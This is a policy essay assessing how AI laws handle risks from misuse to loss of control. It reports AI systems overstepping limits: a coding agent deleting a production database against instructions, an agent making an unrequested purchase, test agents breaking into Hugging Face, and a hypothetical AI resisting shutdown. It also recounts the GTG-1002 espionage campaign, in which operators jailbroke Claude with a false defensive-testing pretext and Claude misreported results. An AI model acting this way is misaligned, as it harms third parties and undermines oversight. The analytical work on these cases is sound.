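# Can existing regulation handle AI as its risks grow from misuse to existential threat?

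## The four stages of risk and the rules now in force

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, agencies and official standards that governments use to try to limit harm from AI systems. Most of it is new. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California and New York adopted laws on the most capable models in 2025, and Illinois did the same in July 2026. The US federal government has relied mostly on arrangements that companies join voluntarily. Older laws against fraud, computer intrusion and negligence also apply to AI, though they were not written for it.

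The question is whether these rules can cope with a danger that escalates quickly, from tools that people misuse to systems that might escape human control for good. A change in the kind of harm is harder for the law to handle than an increase in the amount, because each rule depends on certain conditions. A fraud statute requires a fraudster, a damages suit requires a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay, and incident reporting requires incidents that somebody survives and learns from. These rules work well enough for the harms they were built for, but the conditions they depend on may be missing when the kind of harm changes. For example, if an AI system breaks into a company's servers unprompted, there may be no person with the intent that a criminal conviction normally requires.

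*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate beyond human control, makes a related complaint about current governance. It argues that risk-based regulation assumes regulators can foresee harms, ethics guidelines depend on voluntary compliance, and learning from experience after release is a problem if the harm may be irreversible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that models have now found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission. These risks were hypothetical when California passed its law.

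### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a more precise definition, and most have set a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the American states' threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, so the EU rules cover more models. The AI Act presumes that a model above the EU threshold is a "model with systemic risk" and adds further duties.

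An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it.

Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, including testing, before or without release. A company's strongest model is often one that nobody outside can use yet, so a law that applies only at release would not cover it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, partly covers internal use. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but it also requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must send the state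 a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

A developer gives such explanations in its safety framework, a published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Several companies wrote one before any law required it.

### Four stages

It helps to split the danger into four stages. These are working labels and no statute uses them.

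Stage 1 is ordinary misuse, in which people use AI to cause harms the law already covers, such as fraud or abusive images. For example, a scammer clones a young woman's voice, calls her father and persuades him to wire money for an emergency that never happened.

At stage 2, catastrophic misuse, AI gives people the means to cause mass harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the biological case as a chain of events: a model has dangerous capabilities, a malicious person uses them to make and release a weapon, and large numbers of people die. As in stage 1, there is still a human culprit, but catching that person afterwards does not undo the harm. A catastrophic cyberattack looks nearer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the AI developer Anthropic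 restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

Stage 3 is unauthorised autonomous action, in which an AI system harms others by acting outside what its developer authorised, but people can still contain it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

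Stage 4 is irreversible loss of control. AI systems act outside human control, nobody can regain it, and the harm could be as great as human extinction. Any example has to be hypothetical, such as a system that has copied itself across data centres in many countries, controls enough money and machinery to keep itself running, and defeats every attempt to switch it off.

The stages can overlap. A criminal might set an agent on one target (stage 1), and the agent might then attack others he never named (stage 3). The stages also need not come in order. Stage 3 incidents have already happened, without any known AI-enabled attack on the scale of a pandemic coming first.

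Chin uses "catastrophic" for harm on the order of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. An existential threat is narrower than either, covering only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

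Experts disagree on whether stage 4 will ever come. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) called the prospect of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence remote and urged policymakers to focus mostly on nearer harms, though it accepted that the danger must be faced eventually. Its argument relied partly on signs that AI progress had slowed, which have not held up. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who likens the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four. A government can ask whether its laws would help if stage 4 came without first settling this disagreement.

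### Degrees of loss of control

Stages 3 and 4 separate what most writers group together as "loss of control". The phrase has no agreed meaning, which matters once it appears in legal texts. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that cheats on a test might meet the first definition, read literally, but it falls far short of the second.

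Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to bring some order to this. They went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They then placed each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. Estimated economic cost stands in for both, and two boundaries cut the resulting graph into three degrees:

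- Deviation covers harm that is small and fairly easy to stop. In one of the report's examples a coding system wiped a company's production database after instructions to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline against its resistance.
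- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

The researchers set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion, the threshold for a national-level event in a 2011 US government assessment, adjusted for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, and its exact position on the graph is only illustrative.

Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control, because no concrete scenario in the literature falls below the $1.4 billion threshold and because the EU Code lists loss of control among systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. This is a reasonable reading of the Code. The lack of smaller scenarios is weaker evidence about the world, since it mostly reflects which scenarios authors thought worth describing. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that some contained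 incidents may be early warnings of worse ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a much lower threshold, under which control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

Stage 3 includes Deviation that harms others and Bounded loss of control, because people can still stop the system in both cases. The stage covers a wide range of severity, and the Hugging Face break-in belongs at the low end with the deleted database, unless it cost more than about a billion dollars. Stage 4 includes Strict loss of control but is somewhat broader, because it also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Stix and colleagues left out that kind of disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain to assess.

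The taxonomy leaves out harms that are small but hard to stop. The researchers used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so in all 12 scenarios, worse harms are also harder to stop. An authority that waits for large losses before it acts would therefore miss a case the graph doesn't include, such as an agent that does little damage but copies itself faster than people can delete it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem when they call loss of control "creeping" and warn that it may be hard to say when control was lost. They also describe their boundaries as inexact.

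### The frameworks

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Framework | What it asks for | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation; for models with systemic risk also risk assessment, mitigation, security and incident reports | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Law; duties apply since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, reports of critical safety incidents | Developers of frontier models, with the heaviest duties on those with large revenues | Law; in force since 1 January 2026 |
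| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Developers of frontier models | Law, signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party | As in California | Law, signed July 2026; first duties 1 January 2027, most from 1 January 2028 |
| US federal policy | Early access to models for government testing; internal controls and outside auditors | Companies that choose to take part | Voluntary; executive order of June 2026, accord of September 2026 |
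| United Kingdom | Access for tests by the government's AI Security Institute | Companies that choose to take part | Voluntary, since 2023; no statute on frontier models |
| China | Security assessments and filings for many generative AI services, and limits on content | Providers of services to the public in China | Binding rules since August 2023 |

Lawyers often describe the three state laws as a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) does so, as does Mondaq, which adds that OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three. Companies seem to be adapting early, but only the California law's main duties already apply. The Illinois law is set apart by its compulsory audits, which are more than a year away. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* dates the first ones to 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine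 says the Illinois whistleblower protections start in 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says 2028.

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including enacted laws, bills and voluntary commitments, and found that they share a core in which a developer writes and publishes a safety framework, assesses its models for dangerous capabilities and takes steps against the dangers it finds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The shared core doesn't set any fixed level of safety. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer decides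 how demanding that framework is on the topics the statute lists.

Federal policy is less settled than its single row in the table suggests. The federal government has used binding power at least once, in June 2026, when an export-control directive cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for people who were not US citizens, according to CSIS. An executive order of December 2025 also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so whether the state laws in the table stay in force depends partly on whether the federal government challenges them. Congress has only bills and discussion drafts. By early December, according to AP, lawmakers had not agreed on what these should contain or whether a federal law should override state laws.

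### Five questions for any framework

Laws this different are hard to compare clause by clause. A more useful test is to take one framework and one stage of risk and ask:

1. Does it cover the system? A law may miss a model because its developer falls under a threshold, or because the harm arises in internal use and the law speaks only of release.
2. Does the authority find out? Somebody has to notice the event, recognise it as one the law cares about, and tell an official.
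3. Can the authority judge the danger? That takes technical staff and access to the model, or evidence from someone other than the company under scrutiny.
4. Can it act in time? It needs both a legal power and a procedure quicker than the harm.
5. Does acting still help? A fine, a recall or a prison sentence does some good only if there is still something left to repair or prevent.

Existing law handles the cloned-voice fraud without much trouble. Fraud law covers the caller whatever tool he used, the father can complain to the police, and a court can judge the deception without knowing how the software works. The authorities act only after the money has gone, but this still helps, because the bank may recover some of it and a conviction stops the fraudster for a while.

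At stage 4 the last question matters most, because an authority with full coverage, prompt reports, excellent engineers and the power to order a shutdown within the hour would still achieve nothing if it acted after control had been lost. The first four questions therefore have to be asked about an earlier moment, when the system has done nothing irreversible and may have done nothing wrong, and when the company that wants to keep running it holds most of the evidence about it.

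## Laws against people who misuse AI

Governments have long dealt with dangerous tools by punishing the people who misuse them, and most AI misuse still falls under laws of this kind. The police identify a suspect, and a prosecutor must prove that the person committed the act with the state of mind the offence requires, which is usually intent for serious crimes. If the court convicts, the sentence stops the offender for a while and is supposed to deter others.

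Offenders are often hard to find, so the law also puts duties on gatekeepers, meaning firms whose services an offender needs. Banks have to check who their customers are, and social networks in many countries have to remove abusive images. For AI, the gatekeepers include the company that runs the model, the platform where its output spreads, app stores, payment firms and, for biological weapons, the companies that make DNA to order. A gatekeeper can block an act before anyone gets hurt, without having to prove intent, but it has to recognise what the customer is trying to do and may lose money by refusing.

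### The Grok images

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to undress people, including children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

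No police force could trace and prosecute users at that rate, so regulators focused on the platform. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it and remove it quickly. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

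The European Commission followed on 26 January with a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The case rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission nevertheless saw no need for immediate measures, because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters.

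The first response took about ten days, which is quick. It is hard to say how much the law contributed, since X was also facing public outrage and the two national blocks. The measures were also incomplete. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images.

The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open at the start of December. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it must first issue a provisional notice and hear the company's reply. After nearly eleven months, it was still gathering evidence to decide whether it had grounds for a notice. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties that specifically protect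 children, partly because X had fixed a fault in its age checks.

The Commission's case was also undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. In an earlier case, the Commission investigated X for two years before fining it €120 million in late 2025 for deceptive design and other breaches unrelated to Grok. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge, according to ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026).

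Some of this delay is necessary for a fair procedure, and a fine that a court later strikes down would achieve little. But the Online Safety Act also has a gap in coverage. In an update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. An image made in a private session with a chatbot that doesn't search the internet is generally outside the Act, unless the image is pornographic or other users can see it. For pornography, the duty is to check users' ages. If the same model made the same picture on X and in its own app, the rules on illegal content would therefore cover only the picture on X.

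The criminal law had a similar gap. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already an offence in Britain, whether or not AI had made it. Creating or requesting such an image of an adult became an offence only on 6 February, about a month after the peak.

### Banning the tool

The EU has since gone a step further and banned the tools themselves. The ban is part of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* sets out the three things that a company or user may not do:

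- put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content
- put a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against it
- use a system to make it

The second item matters most for general-purpose products such as Grok. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, cited by 444, the ban may cover ordinary image generators if their safeguards are inadequate and users can predictably generate such content without significant technical changes. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

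A ban on tools has an advantage over a law on images because the authority doesn't have to wait for a victim to find a picture of herself and complain. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found that about one in six women members appeared in deepfake pornography or had their names associated with it. They criticised the earlier EU rules for applying only after the harm, relying on victims' own reports and placing the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm was on small sites, often offshore.

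Nine of the ten most popular "nudifier" sites were still online on the first day of the EU's ban, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), which cites an analysis by Mantzarlis's publication Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research. According to the Austrian Greens' press release (Grüne, 2026), the researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated photograph to each of the ten sites. None refused it, and five returned a nude image for free. The sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

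One day is too short to judge any law, though governments had known since the summer when the ban would take effect. A worse sign is that some had nobody to enforce it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the regulators that the AI Act required fifteen months earlier, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

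The sites are easier to reach through their suppliers than through their owners. Grüne report that eight of the ten let users log in with a Google account, all ten use the network company Cloudflare, and at least five accept payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. A site that lost all of these would struggle to make money, wherever its owner lives. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent questions to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta. Its announcement doesn't mention any questions to the payment or network companies. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, hosts and payment providers to have a legal duty of due diligence. This seems the most promising change because it doesn't depend on finding the person behind the site.

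The old mechanism works at stage 1, though slowly and with gaps. Legislators can close a gap after a scandal, as Britain did in February and the EU did in July. This does little for the people already in the pictures, but it prevents some later abuse.

### An attacker out of reach

At stage 2 the attacker may be a government. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts to break in succeeded.

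The operators chose the targets and built a system that passed Claude one small task at a time. To get around Claude's safeguards, they told it it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Claude then scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

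These figures come from Anthropic, and outside security researchers complained that the report contained too little technical evidence for anyone to verify them. The campaign was espionage and caused nothing close to mass harm, but it is relevant to stage 2 because an attacker could use the same methods to shut down hospitals or a power grid.

Breaking into computers is already a crime in the United States and most other countries, so a new offence of hacking with AI would have added nothing. The difficulty was enforcing the law against hackers abroad. A government can charge them, impose sanctions, protest to Beijing and warn the targets. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, but none of them has stood trial. Suspects do sometimes travel, and Italian police arrested an alleged Chinese state hacker in Milan in July 2025 at Washington's request. But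 a competent intelligence service can prevent such arrests by telling its staff to stay at home.

Anthropic stopped the campaign because it controlled access to the model. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities. It did this on its own initiative, when no American statute on frontier models was in force. Another company might have looked less carefully or kept quiet. If the group had run an openly released model on its own computers, no company could have stopped it by closing accounts.

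### Biological weapons

For biology, the best evidence on ordinary people comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

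With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The researchers pooled results across tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI somewhat lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The models seem not to have given novices the skills of a virologist, but they may have helped a little.

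The larger limitation is that the trial ran from June to August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have come out. The trial also tested typical novices, whereas the danger comes from a rare person who is unusually able and persistent.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports its safety tests, states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is the developer's own assessment, and it doesn't contradict the trial. A model could greatly help a trained team stuck on one difficult problem but do little for a beginner who fails because his cell cultures die. The trained team is harder for criminal law to deal with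 because it is better at hiding and may have a state behind it.

Criminal law has the advantage of covering preparation as well as use. In the United States, developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon can bring life imprisonment, even if nobody releases it. The police can therefore step in early if someone reports the preparations to them.

Companies that make DNA to order are in a good position to stop an attacker who wants to build a virus, because the attacker normally has to buy pieces of its genome. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences, checks who the customer is, and refuses or reports suspicious orders. Most of this screening has been voluntary. The 2024 US framework told federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen, and a presidential order of May 2025 called for a revised version. The European Commission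 proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

Tests of the screening have been discouraging. In an experiment reported in 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt of MIT got the FBI's approval to order disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. AI may make evasion easier. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Many got past the screening software. After its makers patched it, the software still missed about 3% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Missing 3% may be acceptable if suppliers also check their customers, but it is much less reassuring while an attacker can go to a supplier that doesn't screen.

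### Where punishment breaks down

Punishment can fail because the offender is far away. It can also fail because he is anonymous, even if he lives in the same city as the police. A careful attacker can open an account with stolen identity documents, route his traffic through other countries and split a request into harmless-looking parts across several AI services, so that each company sees only one part.

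Deterrence also assumes that offenders expect to live to stand trial. On 1 January 2025 a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He shot himself just before the blast, so no legal punishment could have deterred him. A person who wants to start a pandemic may be equally indifferent to prison, because a contagious virus threatens its maker too. The law can still work at stage 1 despite some people like this, since each does limited damage and most offenders care about punishment, but at stage 2 a single undeterred person may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

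At stage 3, intent is missing. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and there is no published evidence that any OpenAI employee wanted the agents to break into Hugging Face. A prosecutor might try to prove recklessness instead, since some offences, such as involuntary manslaughter, require less than intent. But these offences generally require a death or some other specific harm, and a break-in that only exposes data may fit none of them. The developer may still have to pay damages even if it isn't guilty of a crime.

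### Existing law as the main tool

Some people would still make existing law the main tool for governing AI, and they have a decent argument. Misuse is already hurting large numbers of people, while loss of control has so far done little damage and its worst forms are hypothetical. Laws on fraud, hacking and abuse apply whatever technology the offender uses, so they don't go out of date with each new model. They also leave the great majority of users alone, whereas restrictions on a model affect everyone who uses it.

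Narayanan and Kapoor add a technical reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model that writes a persuasive email often has no information about whether it is for marketing or for a scam, because that depends on what the sender does with it. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers. Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions in the EU is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

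The Grok case supports this view only in part. Child sexual abuse images are clearly illegal, the company was well known and the evidence was public, yet regulators in London and Brussels had reached no decision by early December. Better enforcement would have helped, as Vergnolle argues, but bringing the standalone Grok service under the British rules on illegal content requires new legislation.

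The claim that misuse is more pressing is probably right in that misuse causes more harm today, but laws against misusers may not be enough for the worst cases. Stage 1 misuse happens thousands of times a day, so the authorities can learn from failures and catch repeat offenders they missed earlier, but they would have no such chance to practise before a pandemic. Defences outside the model also depend on the people who run them, and in biology 36 of 38 suppliers failed the test.

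Existing criminal law should therefore remain the main tool at stage 1, with quicker enforcement and wider duties on payment and hosting companies. At stage 2 it is still useful against plotters whom the police hear about in time, but most of the protection has to come from gatekeepers that refuse to help attackers. DNA suppliers should be required to screen both orders and customers. AI developers should be required to watch for misuse and block it, but this only helps if the requirement covers the developers whose models an attacker would choose.

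## Which models and developers the law covers

Laws on frontier models impose duties before anyone has been hurt, and often before anyone knows what a new model can do. They therefore can't define whom they cover by the harm done, as a fraud statute does. They rely on facts that are easier to establish early, mainly how much computation went into training a model, how much money its developer makes and whether the developer has released it.

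### The triggers in force

Under California's SB 53, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

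Only large developers need a safety framework. A company that passes the compute line but not the revenue trigger has to publish a basic report with each release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Shortly before the bill passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported that its sponsors had raised the revenue trigger from $100 million and dropped all models below the compute line to address opponents' objections.

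The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it at least matches the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares these models to a jet engine that could go into many kinds of aircraft, because a model may be risky before anyone has decided what to use it for.

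The Act's duties also depend on release, because they fall on a "provider", a company that places a model on the EU market. A company can be a frontier developer under SB 53 without releasing anything. This difference matters most at stage 3.

### Estimating training compute

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but anyone who knows the size of a model and its training data can estimate it:

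training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust it. These add up to the 6 in the formula. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula includes only the active ones.

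Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This amount of training compute is nearly ten times the EU threshold but 4% below California's. Under the AI Act, the model would be presumed to carry systemic risk, but SB 53 wouldn't cover it. The developer could bring the model over California's threshold by training it on about 5% more text, which would make little difference to what it can do.

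Initial training accounts for only part of the total compute. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. SB 53 counts this compute, along with compute used for fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, count compute used for anything meant to improve a model before deployment, including generating artificial training data.

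When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as the initial training. If the same were true of the example model, its total would be about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, well above both thresholds.

Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after deployment, although giving the same model more time to reason can make it considerably more capable. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's released model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the example. Few companies will ever use that much compute on a modification, and removing the safeguards from an openly released model takes only a tiny fraction of it.

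### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

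If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln r years:

| Fall in the compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times a year (halving every 16 months) | 4.4 years |
| 3 times a year | 2.1 years |
| 6 times a year | 1.3 years |

Suppose that a certain ability took 10^26 FLOP to reach when California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could reach the same ability with 10^25 FLOP by about November 2027, or by about January 2027 if it falls by a factor of 6. The new model would be as capable as one the law was written to cover, but would use only a tenth of the compute that triggers the law.

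The right rate is uncertain. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the law's threshold will drift away from the capability it was meant to capture. It uses the 16-month figure, which OpenAI found in 2020 for image-recognition models and which is probably too slow for language models. Three times a year is close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Six times a year is somewhat above their range, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared models on a common scale of ability, also produced higher estimates than earlier work. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs, so small developers may have gained much less.

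Because the leading companies use more compute every year, a fixed compute threshold also gradually covers models that are well behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably among the first models to pass 10^25 FLOP, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by mid-2025. Covering too many models mostly creates extra paperwork, whereas missing a dangerous one could be much worse. Some models also remain dangerous after they fall behind the frontier. A model that could help someone build a virus in 2026 could still help in 2028, when it may look unimpressive and far more people may be able to train one like it.

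### Compute, company or capability

Compute is useful as a trigger because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and officials can check the figure against a company's chips and cloud contracts. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that compute should be used only as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, not to decide which safeguards they need.

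The objection to a compute threshold is that a model can be capable without using much training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about a third of the EU threshold. A few weeks later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

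Another gap is that SB 53 doesn't cover specialised models of any size, because it requires a frontier model to be general-purpose. It wouldn't cover a model like Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA sequences with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion tokens using about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2's developers kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

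A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it can miss a company that builds a dangerous model before selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars within a year and had no product. Its founders said at the start that they would release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence.

A spending threshold would cover such a company. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill, House Bill 4668, that would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, regardless of how much compute it used. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues more broadly for regulating the company, because much of the risk comes from how a developer runs its whole operation, which a law written around individual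 models can miss. For example, a company's security affects every model it holds, including the ones it never releases.

Spending is also an imperfect test of which developers the law should cover. A small team with an unusually efficient method would fall below the threshold, as would someone who downloads a capable model and removes its safeguards. A large company that trains only harmless models might needlessly have to write a safety framework, unless coverage also depends on what the company builds.

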